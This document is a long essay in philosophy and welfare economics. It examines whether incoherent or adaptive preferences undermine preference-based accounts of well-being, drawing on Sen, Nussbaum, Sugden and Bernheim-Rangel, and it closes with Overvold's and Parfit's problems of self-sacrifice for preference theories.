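Every offer between 300 and 700 rupees is unranked against the card, including the one the council actually made. The card is neither better nor worse than 350 rupees or 650 rupees, although 650 is better than 350. If the medians for the mug belonged to one person, her unranked range would be $4, which is more than the value she gave the mug when choosing. Considering more ways of presenting the choice can only widen the range, because *x* then has to be chosen in more situations. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if we included every conceivable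 situation, people's choices might be almost useless as a guide.

Their ranking does have the important virtue that it can't contain a cycle. Suppose someone takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. When all three are on offer, she must still take one, say *a*. She has then chosen *a* when *c* was available, so the ranking doesn't put *c* above *a*, and there is no cycle. As a result, any finite menu contains at least one option that no other option on it outranks.

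The ranking also never contradicts a choice that it includes, so by itself it can't help with adaptation. If Jayamma turned down an equal share of her husband's wages, sharing them couldn't be better for her on this definition. Bernheim and Rangel do allow analysts to exclude choices made in unsuitable conditions, such as choices that fail Bernheim's later test for mistakes. But both of Kamala's choices pass that test, because she fully understands the card and the money.

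Sugden doubts even this modest filter. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden discusses an experiment by Bernheim and others in which people valued pairs of equivalent investments, one described by its final payout and the other by its rate of return. When someone who misunderstood compound interest valued the two differently, the experimenters took the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that payouts and rates of return are like two languages for the same investment, and neither is more correct.

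Bernheim's argument about this example seems stronger. Someone who thinks that $100 will grow to $200 in ten years at 10 per cent is wrong about what she will receive, because it will grow to about $259. But Sugden is right that many people never work out a figure, and then the economist has no false belief to correct.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that economists who purify preferences assume, without psychological evidence, that each of us has a way of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered. In effect, these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside every person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Purified preferences have to be consistent, or a policymaker can't use them to decide what to do. They also have to express the person's own view of what matters, since otherwise the policymaker could measure her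 welfare directly and leave preferences out. But nothing guarantees that a person's own view is consistent, so the economists have to assume that this way of reasoning exists, and they haven't described it.

The strongest support for this charge comes from a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria and picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and all the information ever published. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing he knows determines how to weigh one against the other, he does not seem to be making a mistake by taking whichever is at the front. If we insisted that a rational person must be consistent, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, and we would have no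 reason to think Joe had held it all along.

This is a more basic problem for the ideal version than whether anyone can take in complete information. Even if Kamala had an ideal advisor who knew everything, there might be no answer for the advisor to give. Complete information would help Kamala more than it would help Joe, because she would know whether she will fall ill this year. But if she will have a minor but painful infection, she still has to weigh the pain against 500 rupees.

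*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Economists can use structural rationality as a standard for preferences without claiming that anyone has a hidden reasoner who meets it. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, similarly says that economists can specify when people have consistent informed preferences without positing an inner agent or identifying the mental process behind those preferences.

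These replies answer the complaint about psychology, but not the problem of SuperReasoner. Kamala could make her preferences coherent by valuing the card at 300, 500 or 700 rupees in both situations. Structural rationality requires her to pick one value but doesn't determine which.

Thoma (2020) considers the objection powerful against many recent proposals. But as Sugden reports her view, it need not apply if a person's latent preferences are those she would reach by reasoning well from her current interests, without changing the fundamental ones. Sugden answers that a person's sense of her own interests may depend on context as much as her choice of snack does. He cites Kahneman's observation that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. If Sugden is right, Kamala's answer to what matters most to her would differ between the clinic and the market.

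Fumagalli also says that people's choices are rarely so inconsistent that economists can't reconstruct informed preferences from them. This is probably true of the cases that worry critics of preference satisfaction. Once the women near Mahabubnagar knew what was wrong with their water, it is hard to imagine any wording of the choice that would have led them to pick it over clean water at the same distance. Defenders of purification can narrow their claims. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman, one of their main targets, doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

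### More opportunity, whatever she wants

Sugden's own solution is to stop relying on preferences. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden 2004) introduced the standard that he later developed in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. Under this standard, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whatever she prefers and however inconsistent her preferences are. Her opportunities are the options she can choose from, and she has more of them if she keeps all her old options and gains something else that she might conceivably want.

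Kamala can have the card or 500 rupees whichever way the council asks. Her opportunities are therefore the same, and judging them doesn't require finding out which answer shows her true preference. If the council gave out cards and banned people from selling them, she would have less opportunity.

Sugden defends the criterion by comparing it to choosing a pension. A thirty-year-old doesn't know whether at seventy she will want to take a cruise, pay for care or leave her money to stray dogs. She can still see that a bigger pension would be better, and a financial adviser can tell her so without a view about how she should live. Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens in the same way. As a contractarian, he looks for arrangements that each person could accept from her own point of view, rather than asking what an impartial planner would think best for everyone.

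The argument also relies on an account of responsibility. Suppose Kamala sells her card in June and wishes in July that she hadn't. Economists often model such a person as several selves with conflicting interests. Sugden thinks of her as one continuing person who regards both the sale and the regret as her own and takes responsibility for them. On this view, her options in July are also opportunities for *her*, although she doesn't know in June what she will want. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden says that accepting one's future preferences in advance is just delegating future decisions to oneself.

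Economists have often worried that people with inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit. If someone will pay a little to swap *a* for *b*, *b* for *c* and *c* for *a*, a trader can leave her with the good she started with and less money. Sugden (2004) models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from such consumers, and shows that it satisfies the opportunity criterion in equilibrium. He suggests that competition makes the overall effect of this trading benign. This is reassuring only if opportunity is the right standard, because the result doesn't imply that these consumers are happy with what they end up with.

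### How far Sugden agrees with Sen

Sugden and Sen both judge people's situations largely by what is open to them, and both can say that Sunita loses something when an option she would never take disappears. Neither thinks that satisfying someone's existing preferences settles how well off they are. The opportunity criterion also handles some cases of adaptation simply. Because the kiln never promotes women, Jayamma has less opportunity than the men there, whether or not she minds.

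But Sen cares about opportunities to achieve things that people have reason to value, and Sugden refuses to judge anybody's reasons. By Sugden's criterion, a village's people gain opportunity if they get a literacy class, and also if the shop adds a forty-first colour of bangle. The criterion doesn't rank the class above the bangle, and it includes nothing like Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

Sugden and Sen also describe opportunities differently. In Sugden's market model, a person's opportunities are the bundles of goods she can get by trading at market prices. By that measure, the richer of Sen's two poor men has more opportunity because he can buy more food, even though he has less capability to be well nourished.

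The most important practical difference is about distribution. Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a threshold, whereas Sugden starts from what people already own. Fumagalli objects that if past injustice explains who owns what, this starting point tends to perpetuate the injustice. He adds that many of those affected could reasonably reject the result, which is a serious problem for a contractarian. For example, a woman who owns nothing and can sell only her labour may agree that more opportunity is better and still ask why she has so little.

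### Objections to the criterion

Sugden's criterion also leaves many situations unranked. It can compare a person's opportunities in two situations only if one set contains everything in the other. Most reforms remove some options and add others. If the council closes the literacy class and opens a clinic, for example, the criterion can't rank people's individual opportunities before and after the change.

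Sugden also proposes a criterion for whole economies. Roughly, an economy meets it if every trade that any group of people could make among themselves is either open to the group or worse for some member than something she can already have. In his reply to critics, he suggests that opportunity in this sense increases when two separate economies begin to trade with each other, even if changing prices leave some individuals with fewer options. This allows more comparisons but makes the pension analogy less persuasive, because those individuals are like someone whose pension has shrunk. Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes that a reform should also let people stick to what they chose before, and shows that redistribution can make free trade acceptable on this basis.

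People also sometimes want fewer options, like the diner who would rather go to a restaurant without hamburgers. Sugden's ideal responsible person does not want to restrict her own future choices, and his formal model gives no value to opportunities to do so. He admits that some people want to be constrained, for instance to avoid addictive products, but says such cases are exceptional. Fumagalli thinks they are common, and Toussaert's experiment on tempting options supports him. Sugden has a stronger case when he rejects the idea that having many options generally overwhelms people. He points out that later research failed to replicate the best-known experiment on this, in which shoppers bought less jam when they could sample more kinds.

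A deeper objection is that having options isn't enough if a person isn't in control of how she chooses. Sen separates the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is what people can actually achieve, from its process aspect, which includes whether they decide for themselves and whether others interfere. He thinks the process aspect also includes being free to question the norms one has absorbed. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a related objection based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel autonomous and competent. It argues that since Sugden understands agency as a person's sense of being in control of her actions, he should accept that people need certain abilities as well as opportunities.

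Replying to similar criticism from Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, Sugden compares agency to health. Both contribute to most people's well-being, and people can pursue either by choosing among their opportunities, for instance by taking a more interesting job instead of a better-paid one. He doesn't see why a theory of opportunity should tell them to. He concedes that his book ignored the possibility that expanding some people's options might directly weaken other people's sense of agency, as could happen if a new hypermarket changed the tastes of a whole town.

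This reply works for people who know their options and can think about them, but it works badly for Vasanti, whose family was willing to take her back before she knew it. Leaving was arguably already one of her options, but she lacked the information. Sugden can accept giving people information, since he allows policies that correct errors people would themselves acknowledge. He has more difficulty with the official who persuades women that reading isn't for them and leaves the literacy class open. The women have the same options as before, so by the criterion they have lost nothing, although the campaign has made them less able to use one of those options. Both Sen's process aspect and an informed-preference theory can explain what is wrong here.

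### What incoherence favours

Incoherence is a strong objection to the ideal version, on which every person has a complete set of true preferences that we could in principle discover. It is a much weaker objection to a looser view, on which preferences determine what is better for someone when they stay the same across reasonable ways of presenting a choice, and otherwise leave the matter open. On this view, Kamala is neither better nor worse off with the card than with 500 rupees, which is easier to believe than that one of her choices must be a mistake. The looser view can still settle questions about clean water and perhaps about beatings, where people's informed preferences are likely to be stable. That stability is an extrapolation, since the experiments discussed here mostly concern things like mugs and snacks.

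When preferences are incoherent, an official can still provide a clinic without knowing the price at which each villager would give up access to it. But somebody has to decide how good the clinic must be to meet Nussbaum's threshold, and how much to spend on it instead of a school. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements, like their choices, can depend on context, and the judgements behind a threshold are unlikely to be an exception. A capability theorist can say that some of these judgements are correct however people frame the question. If so, Nussbaum's list has an advantage over preferences, but that advantage comes from a claim about what is good for people, and inconsistent choices are no evidence for that claim.

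The opportunity criterion works best for questions about rules, such as whether people may sell their cards or whether a new shop may open, because allowing these things often adds options without removing any. It works worst for deciding what to provide. If a council can afford a clinic or a school but not both, neither choice gives the villagers everything the other would have given them. Their informed preferences would help the council decide, provided those preferences stayed the same however the council framed the question.

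## The case for an independent standard: deprivation accepted after reflection

Other preferences cause trouble because nothing shifts them. A woman may still accept her deprivation after she has learned the facts and had time to think, however the question is worded. A council that goes by informed preferences will then leave her as she is. Sen and Nussbaum think it should not, because people can come to want too little and because some things are bad to lack even if the person lacking them doesn't mind. If acceptance can survive reflection, their case depends mostly on the second reason.

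### How people come to want too little

The philosopher Jon Elster modelled his account of adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. As Nussbaum explains it, a preference is adaptive in Elster's sense only if someone wanted a thing, found that he couldn't have it, and stopped wanting it through a process that he neither controlled nor noticed. The change doesn't count if he trains himself to want less, closes off an option on purpose or learns something new about the thing. Elster's test is that if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want.

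Nussbaum thinks Elster's account covers too much. Children who want to fly like birds get over it, and most people who hope to be great opera singers, as she once did, settle for something else. Like Elster's fox, they have stopped wanting what they can't have, and they are usually better off for it. His account also leaves out a woman who has eaten last since childhood and never wanted more, because she had no desire to give up. Sen's account includes her, but his examples are all about things like food, health and schooling, and he doesn't worry about a man of five feet four who stops hoping to play professional basketball. Nussbaum concludes that whether an adaptation is bad depends on what the person has stopped wanting, or never wanted, and that we can't say which wants matter without an account of what people are entitled to.

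Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health near Calcutta, the year after the great Bengal famine. It is probably the one in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". For widowers, Nussbaum gives 45.6 per cent, while Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) gives 48.5, citing Sen's book *Commodities and Capabilities*. Widowers were thus at least 18 times as likely to give one of these answers, even though Indian widows tend to be particularly badly off for food and health care.

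The survey is a very good reason not to allocate clinics by asking people how they feel, since nearly all the clinics would go to the widowers. It is a much weaker objection to informed preferences. A widow who calls her health good might still accept treatment if a doctor offered it, and the survey doesn't show what the widows would have said once they knew what ordinary health was like. Some may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. Nussbaum also infers that their health was worse from the general deprivation of widows, not from an examination of these women.

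Some evidence of deprivation doesn't depend on what anyone reports. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, notes that Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while developing countries had 97. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, so the gap suggests neglect, and Sen says the disadvantage was especially striking among children. A theorist of informed preferences can count these deaths too, since almost anyone would prefer to live, but a survey of how content people are would leave out those who died young.

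Sen also explains how wanting little can *cause* deprivation as well as hide it. He treats a household as a bargain in which both partners gain by cooperating but must divide the gains. Suppose a couple has 12 measures of grain a week, and each would have 2 if they separated. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If each partner cares only about their own share, they get 6 each, because each then gains 4 and 4 × 4 = 16 is the largest possible product. Now suppose the wife has learned to see her interest as three-quarters her own share and one-quarter her husband's. With 4 measures for her and 8 for him, she sees her interest as 5, a gain of 3, and he gains 6. The product, 18, is the new maximum, so she gets 4 measures instead of 6.

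Sen claims only that someone who gives less weight to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal, and that a worse deal now often weakens her position later, not that households follow this exact rule. Both claims are plausible, and they count against treating her acceptance as evidence that the division is fair. They don't yet refute the informed-preference view, because its defenders can ask what she would want once she understood how the bargain works.

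### Bad to lack, whether or not she minds

The argument from intrinsic worth doesn't depend on how people formed their preferences. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, Sen says that when a person cannot get the nourishment she needs, the failure "is itself important, and not made important only because he or she incurs dissatisfaction". In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* he says that an underfed or overworked person is "deeply deprived no matter what the utility metrics say".

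As it stands, this argument mostly refutes the view that welfare consists of feelings. An underfed woman who feels content but would rather eat more has lost something on a preference theory too. To challenge informed-preference theories, the argument needs a case of someone who is deprived but has no frustrated preferences.

Nussbaum comes close to such a case when she imagines that we could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living. We can make her example harder by removing the deception. Suppose a chemical in a region's water makes children grow up wanting very little food. When they are adults, scientists tell them about the chemical, show them how well-fed people live, and offer them an antidote and more food. They think about it for a year and say no. They are thin and often ill, and many die at fifty.

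A defender of informed preferences will first say that these people must have other wants that hunger frustrates, perhaps to see their grandchildren or to walk to the next village without resting. This is a strong reply for any real population, because nourishment is a means to almost everything. But we can suppose that the chemical has also reduced those wants, so that being thin and ill and dying at fifty frustrates nothing they care about. The defender must then say that they are no worse off than if they took the antidote and ate well. Nussbaum can say that they are much worse off, and many people will agree with her.

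The defender can still doubt the intuition. Everyone we have met minds being ill, so we may imagine that these people mind too, deep down. And the antidote would give them new wants, so it isn't obvious that it benefits the people they are now. These doubts are reasonable but don't seem enough to remove the intuition. The troubling thing about these people is how little they want, and on a theory based only on their wants, that cannot make their lives worse.

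### Two women with the same lack

Nobody lives in that region, so a more ordinary case would be useful. Nussbaum's examples don't provide one. She says Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar all came to value things they had undervalued, so their later preferences agree with her list.

Imagine Lalita works at a pottery where men earn 300 rupees a day and women earn 200 for the same work. Only the men vote on hours and orders. No pottery within reach treats women any better. She knows that the law requires equal pay, and that over 250 days the difference costs her 25,000 rupees a year. She has talked about the pay gap in private with women who think she is being cheated, and nobody has threatened her. She has thought about what the money would buy. But she believes that a workshop, like a family, should have men at its head and that wages should reflect this. If the owner offered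 her equal pay and a vote, she would turn them down.

Ruth taught for twenty years, earned a salary and voted in her union. At 45 she joined a religious order, gave away her savings and promised obedience. The order gives her a small allowance, and her superior decides what work she does. She is now 70, and nobody would hire her. Like Lalita, she has low pay and no say, and she has no way to change either. She is glad of the life she has.

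Most people will feel that Lalita has lost something and that Ruth has chosen a way of life, but the standards don't distinguish the two cases so clearly.

| Standard | Lalita | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | no loss | no loss |
| Meta-preferences | no loss | no loss |
| Preferences she could easily have had | a loss, if she could easily have wanted equality | probably some loss, since she once valued a salary |
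| Opportunity criterion | less opportunity than the men | less than she once had, by her own choice |
| Capability list | lacks work on equal terms | lacks it now, though she once had it |

Informed-preference theories treat the two women alike because each wants what she has after learning the facts. Nussbaum's list also treats them alike if we look only at what is open to them today. A theory based on preferences they could easily have had might even find a bigger loss in Ruth's life than in Lalita's, since Ruth could more easily have gone on wanting to be a teacher. A capability theorist can separate the women by their pasts, because Ruth gave up an opportunity her society had given her, while Lalita's society never gave her that opportunity. Nussbaum might still want somebody to make sure Ruth can leave the order, for example by providing a pension she could live on outside it. That would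 fit what Nussbaum says about choice and take nothing away from Ruth.

Suppose the owner offers Lalita equal pay and a vote, and she refuses both. She now has the capability, so on Nussbaum's view society has done what it owes her, and the capability standard agrees with her preferences. Yet she earns what she did before, and for the same reason. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, raises this difficulty in general terms. Someone may have an option but believe that it isn't really open to her or that she shouldn't take it, and a theory that respects her choice will wrongly treat it as free. An independent standard for what people should be *offered* therefore solves only part of the problem. Nussbaum can add that her list also includes the ability to reflect critically on one's own life, but by hypothesis Lalita has used that ability.

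### Whether the history of a preference matters

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has called adaptive preferences a red herring. He thinks that a preference's having been adapted to someone's circumstances doesn't help explain what is wrong with satisfying it. He might be right. If Lalita's preference for lower pay conflicts with what she cares about more, a preference theory can already discount it, however it arose. If it doesn't conflict, we seem to be bothered because low pay and having no vote are bad things to settle for. That complaint would be just as strong if a rich and powerful woman suddenly acquired Lalita's preferences.

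This removes one of Sen's and Nussbaum's two arguments but not the other. Nussbaum would not object much, since she calls the argument from intrinsic worth the "flip side" of the argument from adaptation. She had already replied to Elster that how someone acquires a preference doesn't show whether it is bad.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences more directly. He thinks a preference that someone formed to suit her options can be perfectly rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether she endorses it on reflection. This test gives the right answer about Ruth and the man who gives up basketball, and it also approves of Lalita's preference, which she has reflected on and endorses. Bruckner can accept that result, but the neighbour who is ashamed of being hungry is a reason for caution, since she seems to have acquired her appetite and the standards she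 reflects with in the same way.

If Dorsey is right, it is puzzling that Lalita and Ruth seem so different, because the obvious difference between them is in their pasts. The best explanation is probably that we are making two judgements at once. One is that the pottery treats Lalita unjustly, while nobody treats Ruth that way. The other, that Lalita's life goes worse for *her*, is much less clear, since she would refuse the money and is proud of the way the workshop runs. Apart from the injustice, there is little reason to think she is worse off except the idea that it is good for a person to be an equal.

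### Faulting the conditions and not the person

Calling Lalita's preference adaptive can sound like an insult, because it suggests that she has fooled herself. Several philosophers have tried to avoid this. Rosa Terlazzo looks for a definition of adaptive preferences that still respects the people who have them. Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, calls a preference adaptive when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. On this definition, a person can have an adaptive preference without reasoning badly.

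Khader's definition probably covers Lalita and clearly leaves out Ruth, who chose her life when she had a good salary and a vote. But whether it covers Lalita depends on what she would have wanted if she had grown up where women earned as much as men. That is also an idealized preference, but one based on better conditions instead of better information. If Lalita would have been just as happy with less pay in an equal society, Khader's definition doesn't apply to her, and we still have to ask whether the lack is bad in itself.

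Begon separates two ways in which a preference can be unreliable. It can be a bad guide to a person's own interests, like the fox's opinion of the grapes, or a bad guide to what people are owed. The preferences of the widows in the survey may have been unreliable only in the second way. A widow with little food might sensibly give most of it to her children, because she cares more about them than about herself or because they will look after her when she is old. Eating less may then be best for her in the circumstances, but that doesn't show that widows are entitled to less food than widowers.

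Begon counts a person's rejection of an opportunity as evidence about what people are owed only if she has had that opportunity. Ruth has had a salary and a vote, so her low opinion of them counts. Lalita has never had equal pay or a vote at work, so her opinion of them doesn't count until she has had the chance to try them. This is a sensible rule about evidence, but Begon accepts that someone in Lalita's position may be a good judge of her own interests. Her theory therefore supports Nussbaum's conclusion about justice without Sen's claim that lacking these opportunities is bad for Lalita.

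Begon also makes entitlements depend on what a society can reasonably provide. If people in the sixteenth century were as hungry as the widows, and equally resigned, Begon would let their preferences count as evidence about what they were owed, because nobody then could expect better. This makes sense for entitlements, but it doesn't fit the argument from intrinsic worth, because hunger was presumably just as bad for people then. An independent standard of justice therefore needs a different argument from an independent standard of welfare, and Begon defends the standard of justice.

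Disability shows the risk of overriding preferences that people hold after long experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that, by Nussbaum's list, a disabled person lacks some basic good, so if she prefers her life as it is, a capability theorist must dismiss that preference as adaptive. Begon replies that a deaf or blind person can use her senses fully without having all five. Deaf people who ask for justice mostly want good schools, jobs and recognition of sign language, not compensation for missing music. On this view they already value everything on the list, and other people have failed to provide what they lack. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because no change in schools or buildings would restore what they take away. Even here, Begon says only that an unusual view of what matters shouldn't remove an item from everyone else's list.

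This is a good answer to Barnes, but much of the reason for accepting it comes from what deaf and blind people say about their lives. Someone who put "hearing" on the list and discounted everybody who was content without it could not have discovered the mistake. A defender of informed preferences can fairly say that the list is right because somebody took deaf and blind people's preferences seriously.

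### How common the hard case is

The hard case is someone who lacks an important capability, understands the lack, has thought about it without fear, and still doesn't want the capability. Most of the evidence for adaptation shows something weaker. Tania Burchardt, whose study Robeyns describes, used a survey that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Even among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, those from deprived backgrounds made systematically different choices. Burchardt calls this an injustice, and it may well be one. But these teenagers could have stayed, and we can't tell from the pattern which of them had thought carefully about the choice. Some may have left school because their families needed the money.

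Khader warns against this kind of misreading. An observer may mistake a lack of alternatives for a psychological effect, miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture. If Lalita had taken the job at the pottery because she could bring her baby, we might wrongly think that she didn't value equal pay. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt in the way critics suppose. Baber also thinks that real adaptation is rare. Begon expects that few people with severe impairments think freedom from pain or the ability to move unimportant, but knows of no research in which they were asked. Researchers tend to ask them how well they think their lives are going, and someone can be content without thinking that what she lacks is worthless.

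This suggests that the hard case is very rare for food, health and freedom from violence, because lacking them gets in the way of so many other things. It is probably more common for equality at work and a say in decisions, because a person can understand those well and still think they are not for her. People with plenty of schooling have shared Lalita's view of how a workshop should run.

To find out, a researcher could arrange equal pay and a vote for six months at potteries like Lalita's, and promise that any woman could return to the old terms afterwards. She could interview the women alone, use interviewers who disagreed with each other about equality, and check that each woman could say what she would gain and lose. If almost everyone kept the new terms, the preferences for the old ones came mostly from inexperience. If a fifth of the women went back and still preferred the old terms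 a year later, they would be good evidence that people like Lalita exist, though they would have had the opportunity that she lacks. It would be harder to interpret the choices of the women who kept the new terms, because during the six months they might have discovered what they had wanted all along or developed new wants.

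## Well-being, agency and goals that are not about one's own life

Lalita turns down equal pay because she believes that a workshop should have men at its head. This belief is mostly about workshops, so she could hold it and still think that another 25,000 rupees a year would do her a lot of good. In that case, she is giving up money for an arrangement she believes in. Someone who defines welfare by everything a person prefers can't describe her that way, because on this definition, if she prefers the old terms all things considered, they are better for *her*.

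### Well-being and agency

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen looks at people from two perspectives and argues that neither can subsume the other. The first is well-being, which concerns how well a person's own interests are going, and the second is agency, which concerns her as someone who judges and acts, with goals that may have little to do with those interests. Within each, Sen distinguishes what she has achieved from what she is free to achieve. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve one's own well-being, and agency freedom is the freedom to pursue any goal one values. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, points out that agency goals can include the well-being of strangers, or things that don't directly concern any particular person.

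*Reasoning about Development* (Wells 2013) applies all four categories to Mohandas Gandhi, who began a "fast unto death" in 1932 against untouchability and a British plan for separate untouchable constituencies.

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | He was poorly nourished | He could have been well nourished and chose not to be |
| Agency | He reached a short-lived understanding with B. R. Ambedkar, a rival who claimed to represent untouchables | He could put a moral cause ahead of his own well-being |

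Agency freedom can also rise while well-being falls. In "Rational Fools", Sen separates sympathy from commitment. If it makes you sick to know that other people are being tortured, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment, which Sen says "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Suppose Farida, a clerk at a police station, has this kind of commitment to stopping officers from beating prisoners, but has nobody to tell. Then a lawyer opens an office nearby and starts collecting statements. Farida's agency freedom rises, because she can now do something about the beatings. Her well-being freedom is no lower, because she can still keep quiet and keep her job. She gives a statement, the beatings stop, and the police dismiss her. She has achieved something she cared about but is worse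 off, even though she gained an option and lost none.

### What unrestricted preferences take in

Farida knew what would happen and preferred to speak. A theory that ranks lives by informed preferences therefore implies that she is better off without her job. That conclusion seems to confuse what she achieved as an agent with what happened to her well-being.

The same theory also counts events that never touch a person's life. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, and they never meet again. Later, without Parfit's knowing, the stranger recovers. If the best thing for someone is whatever best fulfils all his desires, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

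The philosopher Mark Overvold found a more serious problem. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) retells Overvold's example of a father who isn't rich and wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive college. The father ends his life so that they can have his life insurance. Heathwood adds that the father knows what would happen if he lived. His sons would have decent but less happy lives, and he would eventually get over his guilt and have a long and satisfying life.

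Overvold argues in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* that an act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. If the father acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do. If he is also fully informed, what he most wants is what he ideally prefers, and on an unrestricted theory that is best for him. So his act isn't against his interest, and he sacrifices nothing. The same reasoning applies to every voluntary and informed act, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible by definition. Brandt accepted the criticism and agreed that he must have some desires whose satisfaction isn't in his interest.

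Better information makes this problem worse, if anything. If the father had misjudged what he was giving up, a defender of the informed-preference view could say he was mistaken about his own good. But he knew what he was giving up, so the defender cannot count it as a loss to him.

### Counting only desires about one's own life

The obvious repair is to count only a person's desires about her own life, as Parfit's Success Theory does. Parfit notices that people can get round this restriction by rewording their desires. An exile who can't contact his children might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about the exile's own life, so on this theory his life goes no worse if an avalanche kills one of his children without his knowing.

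But Parfit does count the exile's wish to be a successful parent. If the children's lives go badly partly because of mistakes the exile made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, even if he never finds out. Parfit adds that this holds after the exile's death too, because if it doesn't matter that he never learns of the failure, it can't matter that death is the reason he doesn't.

This handles the case of the stranger but not always that of self-sacrifice. Overvold's father could say that he most wanted to be a father who provided for his sons. That seems to be a desire about his own life. His death satisfied it, and on the Success Theory its satisfaction still counts after he died. If the desire is strong enough, his death may again be best for him.

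Overvold's own restriction is stricter. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, a 1991 paper by Brandt, describes it as counting only desires that involve the person's being alive when they are satisfied. The sons can go to college whether or not their father is alive, so his desire that they go doesn't count, and his death is a sacrifice again. Brandt finds the restriction counterintuitive, and Heathwood explains what is wrong with it. If what you most want tonight is for your team to win, and it does, then surely something has gone well for you. The same is true of the success of your children or of a cause you have worked for. Much of what people care about most isn't strictly about themselves, and a theory that ignores all of it loses much of the appeal of judging lives by what people want.

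Another restriction is based on effort instead of subject matter. Keller (2004) discusses the view that achieving any goal adds something to a person's welfare, even if the goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel. If only achieved goals count, Parfit gains nothing from the recovery of a stranger he did nothing to help, while Farida gains something from ending the beatings. This fits many people's sense that work for others can make one's life better. But it counts what Sen calls agency achievement as welfare, and the father would gain too, because he also achieved his goal. Replacing desires with values, as Watson does, wouldn't obviously help. Raibley acknowledges in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* that a theory based on what people value also faces objections about self-sacrifice and disinterested values.

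### Harsanyi's personal and ethical preferences

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's personal preferences, which guide her everyday choices, from her ethical preferences, which she has when she makes herself impartial, for instance by imagining that she has an equal chance of being anyone in her society. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 9, 6 and 0, and another gives each of them 4. The person who would get 0 under the first policy has a personal preference for the second but an ethical preference for the first, because an equal chance of being any of the three would give her an expected utility of 5 rather than 4.

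If only personal preferences bear on a person's welfare, she can vote for the first policy and still count as worse off under it. So this division allows some self-sacrifice. It doesn't account for the sacrifice of Overvold's father, because Harsanyi accepts that personal preferences can give special weight to family and friends. The father is partial to his own sons, so his wish is a personal preference, and satisfying it counts towards his welfare.

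The division doesn't help much with Lalita either. Her belief that men should run workshops is an ethical preference in Harsanyi's sense only if she would still hold it when imagining an equal chance of being any of the potters. If she holds it only because of how she thinks households and workshops should be organized, it fits neither category well. Harsanyi wanted to explain how people with different interests could agree on what morality requires, and for that he didn't need to separate a person's own good from the good of those she loves.

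### What one would want for someone one cares about

The philosopher Stephen Darwall accepts Overvold's objection. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he proposes that what is good for someone is what one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. Unlike an ideal advisor account, this doesn't depend on what a better-informed version of her would want.

Darwall's account has plausible implications in all these cases. A friend who cares about the father would want him to live. A friend who cares about Farida might admire her for speaking out and still wish, for her sake, that she had her job back. Nobody would want a stranger to recover for *Parfit's* sake. Darwall can also explain why the friend shouldn't simply stop Farida from speaking out, because he distinguishes respecting someone's decisions from caring about her welfare.

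The drawback is that Farida's own preferences no longer determine what is good for her. The friend still has to know what to want for her. If the friend goes by Farida's preferences, stopping the beatings will come first, and she will have to decide which of the other preferences concern Farida's own life, which is the decision the theory was supposed to help with. If she goes instead by her own idea of what makes a life go well, such as health, friends and secure work, she is using something very like Nussbaum's list.

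### Adding up satisfactions over a whole life

Heathwood thinks preference theorists don't need to restrict which preferences count. In his view, we should compare lives by how often a person gets what she wants or fails to in each, and how strongly she wants it, instead of asking her which whole life she prefers. The life with the best balance is the best for her. This also reduces the need to idealize preferences. If someone goes cycling without knowing it will rain, she does what she most wants, but her day goes badly by her actual preferences, because once it rains she strongly wants not to be out in it.

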